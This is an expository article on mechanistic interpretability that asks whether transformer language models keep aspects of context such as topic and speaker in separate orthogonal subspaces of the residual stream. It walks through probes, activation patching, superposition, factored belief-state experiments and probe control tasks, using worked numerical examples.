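# Whether language models keep context in separate parts of their internal vectors, and how to test such a claim

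## What the claim says and how a transformer stores context

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a network design called the transformer. A model's context is the text it has received so far, and a good prediction can depend on many aspects of that context at once, such as the topic, who is speaking, and which character in a story is the tall one. The network stores all of this as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them.

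Some researchers think each vector has separate parts that each store one kind of information about the context. That would make a model much easier to inspect, because a researcher could read or change the information about the speaker without affecting the topic. Others think the information overlaps, or that its arrangement depends on the situation. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since people use the same phrases for claims of very different strength. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer processes text.

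### One vector for every token

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each token position keeps its own vector, which a stack of layers then revises. For example, *Gaperon*, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

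Layers revise a vector by adding to it. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms one vector at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the arithmetic of layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

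where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what the layer receives and $h_\ell$ is what it passes on. No layer overwrites anything. After ten layers the vector equals the starting vector plus twenty additions, ten from attention and ten from MLPs. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a view that Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, trace to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

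The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. The scaling factor depends on the size of the whole vector, so a large addition anywhere shrinks everything else that later components read. The parts of the vector are therefore never completely separate, even in a model that otherwise keeps its information well apart. Researchers nevertheless usually treat the rescaling as a detail that they can fold into the neighbouring weights.

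An MLP sees one position at a time and cannot bring in anything from elsewhere in the text. Attention does that, and as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. An attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Suppose a model has received "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. The tall one is" and has to produce a name. A head at the final position works like this:

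1. A learned matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a short vector, the query.
2. Two more learned matrices turn the residual stream at each position so far into a key and a value.
3. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the matching entries, add up the results), and a function called softmax converts these scores into weights that sum to one.
4. The head averages the values with those weights, a last matrix stretches the result to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream at the final position.

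Queries and keys determine where an attention head reads, and values determine what it copies. If the query matches the key at the first "tall", and the value there carries "Alice", the head copies the name to the position where the model uses it.

Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole context. Heads are also limited by layer, so a head in layer 3 can read only what earlier positions hold at that same depth. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a head may therefore have to recompute something that an earlier position computes only in a later layer.

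The software that runs a model normally saves the keys and values of all past tokens, at every layer, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The context is therefore stored in both the residual stream at the current position and the saved keys and values of earlier tokens. The newest vector does not have to contain the whole story, because an attention head can fetch Alice's height from the tokens about Alice when a question requires it. If a researcher fails to find a fact in the newest vector, the model may still be able to retrieve it from earlier tokens.

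### A vector of four numbers

In a simplified vector of four numbers, the first two hold the topic and the last two hold the speaker. Cooking is (3, 1), law is (1, 3), Alice is (4, 0) and Bob is (0, 2). When Alice talks about cooking, the vector is (3, 1, 4, 0). When Bob takes over, it becomes (3, 1, 0, 2).

A subspace is a set of directions within the vector space, such as a plane within three dimensions. Here the first two coordinates span one plane and the last two span another. Each part in the claim is a subspace that supposedly holds one kind of information about the context. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the portion of the vector that lies in that subspace, so the projection of Alice's vector onto the topic plane is (3, 1). The two planes are orthogonal (at right angles), which means any direction in one has a dot product of zero with any direction in the other, so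 switching from Alice to Bob doesn't change the projection onto the topic plane.

Real vectors rarely come in such tidy columns. To see why that need not matter, rotate the example. Multiply each vector by one half of the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which turns the space without stretching it:

| Context | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
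| Alice on cooking | (3, 1, 4, 0) | (4, 3, 0, −1) |
| Bob on cooking | (3, 1, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 1, 2) |
| Alice on law | (1, 3, 4, 0) | (4, 1, 0, −3) |

Topic and speaker are still as separate as before, but a change of speaker now alters all four numbers, so anyone who inspected them one by one would conclude that the two are mixed. Half the sum of the four numbers is 3 for both cooking rows and 1 for the law row, which recovers the first topic number. The topic plane still exists, but it is now tilted relative to the coordinate axes.

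Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a meaningful direction can point anywhere. Inside an MLP, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives the coordinates a meaning of their own. Nearly perpendicular directions are also common in high-dimensional spaces. Two directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where zero is a perfect right angle, so near-orthogonality between two directions is weak evidence that training put them there for a purpose.

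To find a tilted plane, researchers commonly use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. For the rotated vectors in the table, "second number minus fourth" is a perfect speaker probe because it gives 4 for Alice and −2 for Bob on either topic. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method and its shortcomings, and Barez and colleagues list several ways in which high accuracy can mislead. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A powerful probe can fit noise. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it. Low accuracy is also inconclusive because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

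Activation patching addresses the leftover problem by changing the model's internal state. In a simple example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some internal state. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the same state with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the likely cause of a shift is the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda state that the result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

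In the four-number example, a researcher could save the vector for Bob on law, (1, 3, 0, 2), and copy only its last two numbers, the speaker part, into the vector for Alice on cooking. If the model then continues as if Bob were talking about cooking, the speaker part does what the hypothesis predicts. Copying all four numbers, which is whole-state patching, would change the speaker and the topic together, so it would show that something at this position matters but not which part.

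### Where the idea comes from

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the usual reference for the idea that the residual stream has parts. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that layers read from and write to linearly. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so "layers can send different information to different layers by storing it in different subspaces." A single head handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap. What a component writes stays in the stream until another component deletes it, and the team saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read. One reason the team gave for the name "residual stream"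 was their belief that it "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token".

This falls well short of a demonstration. The models they reverse-engineered had at most two layers and no MLPs. Their case for subspaces rests mainly on the architecture, in which the residual stream has many dimensions and each head needs only a small fraction of them. They did not measure where a large model stores information about the speaker or the topic. The same passage also contains the best argument against cleanly separate parts. They calculated that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons below for every dimension of the residual stream, and about 100 above that have to read from it. With so many neurons using so few dimensions, some sharing looks unavoidable.

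Later work has found narrow channels of the kind they had in mind. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, reports that the models write features into low-rank subspaces (ones with few dimensions) that later layers read from, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. So some parts of this kind exist in some trained models, but the claim that the whole vector divides this way is much stronger.

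### Three claims under one name

"Partitioned vectors" has no standard definition. In practice the phrase, and others like it, can cover at least three claims.

The weakest version of the claim is that the model keeps a separate vector for each token. Every transformer does this by design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Designers can also build in more separation. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose residual stream is the sum of two vectors. Only attention updates one, and only the feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) update the other. Anyone can confirm this split by reading the code. In an ordinary transformer, any division within a vector comes from training and isn't specified in the code.

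On a stronger reading, each vector divides into orthogonal subspaces that are the same in every context. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) defines such a partition as an orthogonal matrix $R$ together with block sizes $d_1, \dots, d_S$ that add up to the length of the vector. $R$ rotates or reflects the space, and the block sizes then determine where to cut it. In the rotated example, the block sizes are 2 and 2, and $R$ is the same matrix as before because applying it twice restores the original columns.

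That definition is easy to satisfy, because any orthogonal matrix and any list of sizes will cut every vector into pieces that add up to the original. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) splits the residual stream into four orthogonal components, ordered by how close they lie to the model's own prediction, and reports a maximum reconstruction error of 0.0 across all the models tested. This checks the arithmetic, but random vectors would pass the same test. A partition becomes a claim about the model only when someone specifies which kinds of information the pieces correspond to.

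In the third reading, each part holds information about whichever entity currently fills a certain role. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes "slots" defined relative to the current token, one for the entity that the text is describing now and one for the entity just before it. If the text describes Alice and then Bob, Alice's height is in the first slot on the tokens about Alice and in the second slot on the tokens about Bob. A search for a permanent Alice compartment would find nothing in such a model, even though the model stores context in an orderly way. A test of this reading has to track the role as different characters fill it, whereas a test of the fixed-subspace reading has to keep the subspace fixed and vary everything else.

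### The two rivals

The main rival hypothesis is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input with its own direction. A space can't have more mutually orthogonal directions than dimensions, so the features' directions are only almost orthogonal, and when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. They call this interference, and it stays tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

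"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect with very small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, and the output passed through a nonlinear function that could filter out small errors, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. If topic and speaker overlapped like that, a change of speaker would shift every reading of the topic.

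Researchers have not settled how much superposition occurs in large language models. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. The most commonly cited evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but they point to 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which this happened even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

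Superposition and separate parts can coexist, though some people present them as opposites. Huang and Hahn reason that features which exclude one another can overlap with little interference. The speaker can't be both Alice and Bob, for example, so the directions for those names are never active together. Topic and speaker are always active together, so overlap between them would cause interference. Under these constraints, a model would fit many overlapping names into the speaker part but keep that part at right angles to the topic. Overlap between different kinds of information would count against separate parts, but finding superposition somewhere in the vector doesn't establish such overlap.

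The other rival is the joint representation, in which topic and speaker have no separate codes and the model tracks every combination, such as Alice on cooking or Bob on law. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, define it as the alternative to the factored representation they favour, which gives each independent aspect of the context its own orthogonal subspace. By their count, three possible topics and three possible speakers need eight dimensions in joint form and four in factored form, and the gap grows quickly as more aspects are added. But the joint form never loses information about how the aspects depend on each other, such as whether Bob only ever talks about law.

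### Five questions for any such claim

A claim that a model keeps one kind of context in its own part has to answer five questions.

1. Is the information available? Can a probe read it from the vector?
2. Is it held separately? Can it change while the projection on the other parts stays the same?
3. Does the model use it? Does the output change, in the predicted way, when a researcher changes that part and nothing else?
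4. Can the path be traced? Which heads and MLPs write the part, and which ones read it?
5. Does the result hold in other contexts and in other models?

Published claims often rest on the first question because probes are easy to run, but a yes there doesn't answer the others. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a probe could read the previous character's trait from tokens about the next one, so in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", "tall" is available from the tokens about Bob. When asked whether anyone in the story was tall, the model used the tokens about Alice, not the copy on Bob's. When asked "who came after Alice?", it did use the information about her on Bob's tokens. The answer to the third question therefore depends on the task, and probe accuracy can't reveal it. Probe accuracy can't settle the second question either, since a linear probe can also read "tall" from a joint code for "tall,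 then cool". It also doesn't identify which heads did the copying. And a probe trained on lists of fictional characters may not work on a court transcript or a different model.

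## Deriving predictions that could prove the claim wrong

The claim that a model keeps topic and speaker in separate parts is hard to refute on ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly what the model should have stored. If a probe finds nothing, its designer can always argue that the probe was at fault. Shai and colleagues, who proposed the contrast between factored and joint representations, avoided this problem by generating the data themselves. They built a random process out of known parts and calculated how many dimensions each kind of representation would need. Then they trained small transformers on the output and counted the dimensions in use, a result that could have contradicted the prediction for factored representations.

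### What a good predictor has to keep track of

Their calculation starts with what any predictor must remember about the past. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin flip, and repeats the cycle. The process has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer sees only the digits and has to infer the state from them.

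At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a coin flip, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer gives 2/3 to "coin flip next" and 1/3 to "0 next". If another 1 follows, it must have come from the coin flip, and the observer knows the state from then on. If a 0 follows, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

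For a general process, each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$. Its entries give the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting $x$. If $\eta^{(\varnothing)}$ is the row of starting probabilities and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then the probabilities after the context $x_1, \dots, x_\ell$ are

$$\eta^{(x_{1:\ell})} = \frac{\eta^{(\varnothing)}\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)}}{\eta^{(\varnothing)}\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

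The denominator only makes them add up to one. Shai and colleagues call this the predictive vector. Two contexts with the same predictive vector have the same probabilities for all future tokens, so a predictor needs no other information about them. The vector holds more than the probabilities for the next token. In the example, 0 and 1 are equally likely both after "10" and when a coin flip is due, but the digits after the next one follow different patterns in the two cases.

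The 2024 experiment tested whether a transformer represents such a vector. The process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The probabilities of the three states sum to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible contexts form a fractal. The team trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per vector on Mess3 sequences, then fitted a linear regression from its final residual stream to the correct probabilities. The regression reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which context belonged to which point, the regression mapped every context to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from arbitrary data. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later gave evidence that transformers compute these probabilities with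 a parallel and only partial version of the textbook update.

Mess3 has only one hidden state to infer at a time. The 2026 paper asks what happens when there are several.

### When separate beliefs lose nothing

Suppose a text has one of three topics and one of three speakers, and the context so far supports these probabilities:

| | Alice (0.6) | Bob (0.3) | Carol (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (0.5) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
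| Law (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Sport (0.2) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A joint representation stores the nine numbers inside the table. They add up to one, so the ninth follows from the other eight and the representation needs eight dimensions. A factored representation stores only the margins. Each margin has three numbers that add up to one, so the topic and the speaker need two dimensions each, or four in total.

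The margins determine this table, because every cell is the product of its row and column probabilities. Such a table is called a tensor product, written $\eta_{\text{topic}} \otimes \eta_{\text{speaker}}$. The next token can break this pattern. Suppose a word is especially likely when Bob talks about law, but not when Bob talks about cooking or when Alice talks about law. Reading that word raises the probability of only the Bob-and-law cell, so the table is no longer the product of its margins.

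Shai and colleagues therefore require conditional independence, which they define as

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

for every token $x$, where $N$ is the number of factors (their word for the independent parts of the process). In words, once the observer has seen the token, the probabilities for each factor can be updated without looking at the others. A table that starts as a product then stays one after any context, and the margins always suffice to rebuild it. The condition is less strict than full independence. One factor may influence what another does next, as long as the influence runs through tokens that the observer can see.

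For factors with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states, the two representations need

$$D_{\text{joint}} = d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N - 1, \qquad D_{\text{factored}} = (d_1 - 1) + (d_2 - 1) + \cdots + (d_N - 1)$$

dimensions. Five three-state factors need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 in joint form and 5 × 2 = 10 in factored form.

The two forms contain the same information here, because four numbers determine the whole table, but measurements can still distinguish them. As the four numbers vary, the table's nine cells trace out a curved surface that bends through all eight dimensions. Standard methods count the flat dimensions that a cloud of points occupies, so they give different counts for the two forms.

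### Five hidden processes behind one stream of tokens

The main experiment combines three copies of Mess3 with two copies of a process called Bloch Walk. In these copies of Mess3, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. Mess3 then emits a symbol that matches the new state 60% of the time. Bloch Walk has four symbols. A process with a single quantum bit of memory can generate it, but no machine with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can. Its predictive vector has three entries and, like that of Mess3, varies in two dimensions.

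At each step, each of the five processes emits one symbol, and the five symbols together determine a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a marker for the start of the sequence brings the vocabulary to 433. In one numbering the paper gives, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3, 1 become token 200. If the first symbol is 1 instead of 2, the token is 199. To an untrained transformer, the two tokens are unrelated vocabulary entries, and nothing in the input indicates that they share four of their five symbols.

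The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers, and it learned to predict the next token in eight-token sequences. If it tracks the five processes separately, its vectors should vary in about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own plane and the planes at right angles. The authors also predicted the same structure in models with enough dimensions for the joint form, and even for data that don't factor perfectly.

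### What the trained transformer did

A linear regression recovered the predictive vectors of all five processes from the residual stream after the last layer. By itself, this doesn't favour either hypothesis, because a linear regression can recover them from a joint code too.

The number of dimensions does distinguish a factored representation from a joint one. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Shai and colleagues counted how many of these directions account for 95% of the variance. The count was about 100 in the untrained network, fell below 10 during training, and then settled at 11. A joint representation would need 135 directions rather than the full 242, because its variance is unevenly spread. The measured 11 is close to the 10 predicted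 for a factored representation and far from 135.

A residual stream of 120 numbers can't have 135 dimensions, so the model behind the main result could not have held the joint form even if training had favoured it. The important run is therefore a control with 480 numbers per vector, enough for all 242 dimensions, and it also gave the factored pattern. So did models trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

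A total of 11 still doesn't show that each process has its own plane. To find the planes, the authors used a procedure they call "vary-one":

1. Choose one process, and pick a fixed sequence of symbols for each of the other four.
2. Run the transformer on many sequences that differ only in the chosen process, collect the residual stream vectors and subtract their average. The subtraction removes whatever the four fixed processes contribute.
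3. Repeat this with many other choices for the fixed sequences, and pool the results.
4. Apply PCA. The top directions span the candidate subspace for the chosen process.

The topic and speaker example shows why the pooling in step 3 matters. In a factored code, a change of topic moves the vector within the same two dimensions whoever is speaking. In a joint code, the direction of the move depends on the speaker, so pooling over speakers gives six dimensions for the topic. Pooling over topics likewise gives six for the speaker. These add up to 12, but the whole code has only eight dimensions, so the two subspaces must share dimensions. In the factored code, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the total.

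Shai and colleagues made the same comparison for their five processes. At the start of training, the sum of the processes' separate dimensions was far larger than the dimension of the pooled data. After training, the sum was 14 and the pooled data had 12 dimensions. The sum was higher than the predicted 10 because each Bloch Walk process needed four directions to reach 95% of its variance, where the theory predicts two.

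Equal sums show only that the subspaces have no direction in common, although the paper's appendix treats equality as a sign of right angles. Two lines that cross at 10 degrees have one dimension each and together span a plane, so the sum matches the total, yet the lines are nearly parallel. The paper measures the angles separately with an overlap score that runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller. The two lines would score 0.97. Over training, the score fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the top two directions of each process. These directions carry most of the variance and are enough to recover most of the predicted geometry, but the weaker directions continued to overlap. The paper compared the scores with those of untrained networks, not with the overlap that random subspaces would have by chance.

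The separation begins before the first layer, in the table of starting vectors. The table had no structure before training, but ended up with about 12 significant dimensions. That is the number needed to record a token's five hidden symbols separately (two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol one), so training had in effect split token 200, for example, into its five symbols.

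In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbols of earlier processes changed the behaviour of later ones. These processes were no longer independent, but the chain still satisfied conditional independence. The theory again predicted 10 dimensions, and the trained model used 10.

In both Mess3 and Bloch Walk, the predictive vector corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of the next symbol, so the experiment can't distinguish separate beliefs about five hidden processes from separate predictions of five next symbols. The output layer may also favour the factored form. Under conditional independence, the probability of a token is a product with one term per process, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per process. A transformer computes these logarithms, up to a constant, as weighted sums of the final vector's entries. Separate directions for separate processes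 suit this computation, which could explain why the wide model factored although it had dimensions to spare.

### Data that do not factor

If transformers factor only when doing so doesn't worsen their predictions, we can infer little from the finding about language, where topic and speaker are rarely independent. The authors therefore corrupted the data by replacing the correct token with a random one with probability ε, which they varied from zero to 0.5 across eight training runs.

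This breaks conditional independence because a corrupted token is misleading about all five processes at once. Suppose there are two hidden factors, each with two equally likely states. A genuine token would raise the probability of the first state to 0.9 for both factors, a corrupted one would leave both at 0.5, and the observer thinks either case is equally likely. Each factor is then in its first state with probability 0.7. A factored representation keeps only these separate probabilities, so it would put the probability that both factors are in their first state at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The correct value is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 0.53.

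At every noise level, the models first dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Up to ε = 0.05, they stayed close to the factored pattern. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions, and their predictions improved as they did. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning training tends to find factored solutions even when others would predict better.

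The order of events supports a weaker conclusion at least as well, that training picks up the largest gains first. Most of the available improvement comes from tracking each process separately, and tracking the correlations adds less, so such training would produce the same sequence. A count of 10 also doesn't identify which 10 dimensions the model uses. Even on clean data, the count dipped below 10 before the model had settled, so a low count early in training doesn't reliably indicate factoring. Shai and colleagues also changed their summary. The preprint's abstract attributes the early factoring to an inductive bias. An abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits that phrase and says only that models "gradually expand their effective dimensionality" when noise or dependencies break the structure. It reports no new result that would explain the change of emphasis.

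Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and updates a single running state, matched the prediction less well. A simple recurrent network with 32 numbers in its state needed about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, showed a less clear pattern like that of the 64-number network even with 32 numbers. The comparison is weak because these networks were too small for the joint form. However, a recurrent network with 256 numbers had room for the joint form, and its result was still much closer to the factored prediction. Recurrent networks therefore also tend to factor, though the tendency looks clearer in transformers.

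*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) breaks the condition more cleanly. It trains transformers on the behaviour of two simulated agents that react to each other. When the training data include both agents' actions, the theory predicts a factored belief with 8 dimensions. When the data leave out one agent's actions, the observer's beliefs about the two agents become correlated, and the predicted number rises to about 22. The hidden process is the same in both cases, and only the observer's view of it differs. Transformers trained on both agents' actions needed 16 dimensions on average to explain 95% of the variance, while those trained on the partial view needed 27. The partial view required more dimensions in all ten matched comparisons. The direction of the effect is clear, but 16 is twice the predicted 8, a much looser fit than the 11 against 10 in the earlier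 paper.

### The step to real language models

Shai and colleagues call it plausible that larger models factor in the same way. In a footnote, they argue that frontier models must be under "extreme pressure" to do so, because a joint representation of everything in their training data could never fit. This is a conjecture, since all their experiments used small networks and artificial data whose factors they had chosen.

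The argument about space makes a fully joint representation of language very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model uses orthogonal parts, because superposition also saves space. In the experiments, the information needed 10 dimensions and 120 or 480 were available, so the processes could fit without overlapping. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for 2,048 three-state factors at right angles. If language involves more than that, some must overlap, however strongly training favours separation. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that dimension counts of this kind can't detect features in superposition.

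It is also unclear what the factors of a natural text are. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents reacting to each other. Since such a factored description always exists, finding one is not a discovery. The description saves dimensions only if the factors are small. A process can also have several factored descriptions, and it is an open question which of them a transformer will adopt. Someone who claims that a language model factors its context therefore has to name the factors in advance, as Shai and colleagues did with their five processes. The vary-one procedure is harder to apply to text, because it holds four processes exactly fixed while the fifth changes. A researcher can swap Alice for Bob, but the new speaker will usually use different words and have a different attitude to the topic.

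Shai and colleagues only observed the residual stream, so they could not show that the model used the parts they had found. In follow-up work, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and left the other agent's belief unchanged. The edit moved the model's prediction about 98% of the way to the one the theory gives for the new combination, though the edit did not work for every process they tried. They also connected up to five agents in a ring, each passing its output to the next. With three, four and five agents, a joint code would need 19, 52 and 124 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, but the transformers stayed within one dimension of the factored prediction. These models, too, were small and learned from artificial data. Ehrlich and colleagues call the search for factored beliefs in pretrained language models, where nobody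 has the correct beliefs to compare with, the "pivotal next step".

### The case that training produces a mess

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, expect that search to disappoint. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept through several unconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. For example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a generated image might also change the leaves in the background.

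Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each image there is drawn by a network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. To make the second network, the researchers kept the layout of the first, reset the weights to random values and trained it to draw the skull by gradient descent, the usual method. Since each neuron has a value at every pixel, they could display each neuron as an image and compare the insides of the two networks.

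In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight might open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, symmetry is missing until the output layer, and changing a weight only distorts the picture. The authors attribute the difference to how each network developed. Visitors to the website selected a symmetric pattern long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited that symmetry, whereas gradient descent optimized directly for the target image.

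The trained network is unlikely to have the same features in simply rotated form, like the tilted planes in the four-number example. Kumar and colleagues displayed the neurons along principal components and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. The disorder remained in both tests. They add that the fine-grained patterns in the trained network look little like any part of a skull. This evidence concerns networks that each produce a single image.

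For language models, the evidence is indirect. In three attempts at each problem, the older model GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues infer that these models use different mechanisms for what should be one skill. But a shared mechanism would fail in the same way if it received a poor input in one of the two cases, so behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. Kumar and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from studies of the internals of networks that play the board game Othello or do arithmetic, which found collections of narrow rules rather than one general method. They concede that GPT-4 no longer makes the counting mistake and that larger datasets or newer architectures may reduce the problem. They reply that correct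 answers don't prove a network's internals are well organised, as the trained skull shows.

Shai and colleagues cite this paper and present their own results as a reason for optimism. The two sets of findings are compatible, though, because Shai and colleagues measured where information lies in the residual stream, while Kumar and colleagues looked at how a network computes its output. A transformer could keep its estimate of the speaker in a clean plane and still compute that estimate through dozens of unrelated rules of thumb.

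The experiments also differ in how much relevant variety the network saw. Shai and colleagues could generate unlimited data in which the five processes combined freely. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture mainly where examples are scarce, and their own network had only one skull to learn from. They suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually uses a single representation of symmetry for all of them. A similar test of the factored hypothesis would be to withhold some combinations of the five processes during training, then check whether the planes stay separate when those combinations appear.

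## Measuring whether two kinds of information are held separately

The vary-one procedure is hard to apply to real text, so researchers usually collect texts labeled by topic and speaker instead. They save the residual stream vectors for these texts and train one probe to predict the topic and another to predict the speaker. They must then check whether the two probes use separate parts of the vector.

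### Controls for the probes

A probe has weights of its own, so it may score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and tried it on ELMo, an older recurrent language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

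A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that low selectivity may mean the representation identifies words well, rather than that the probe is too powerful. The control task gives each word a fixed random tag, and the vector usually records which word it belongs to, so the probe can use the vector to predict the tag.

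A control that targets one specific confusion is more useful for testing claims about separate parts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only their position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

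We can use the same method for topic and speaker by shuffling the topic labels among Alice's texts, and separately among Bob's. A topic probe that relies only on speaker information will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Testing each probe on the other's data

The next step is to change the speaker, keep the topic, and see whether the topic probe's output changes. In the four-number example (before rotation), suppose the training texts contain only Alice on cooking, (3, 1, 4, 0), and Bob on law, (1, 3, 0, 2). A simple topic probe uses the difference between these vectors, (2, −2, 4, −2), as its weights. Alice on cooking scores 20 and Bob on law scores −8, so a cut-off at 6 separates them. But Bob on cooking scores 0, which counts as law, and Alice on law scores 12, which counts as cooking. The probe gets both new combinations wrong because its score depends mostly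 on the speaker.

In this example, the vectors keep topic and speaker completely separate, so the failure comes from the training texts. If all four combinations of topic and speaker appear equally often in those texts, the difference between the cooking average and the law average is (2, −2, 0, 0), and the speaker does not affect the probe's output. A failed cross-test is therefore evidence against separate parts only if the training data were balanced.

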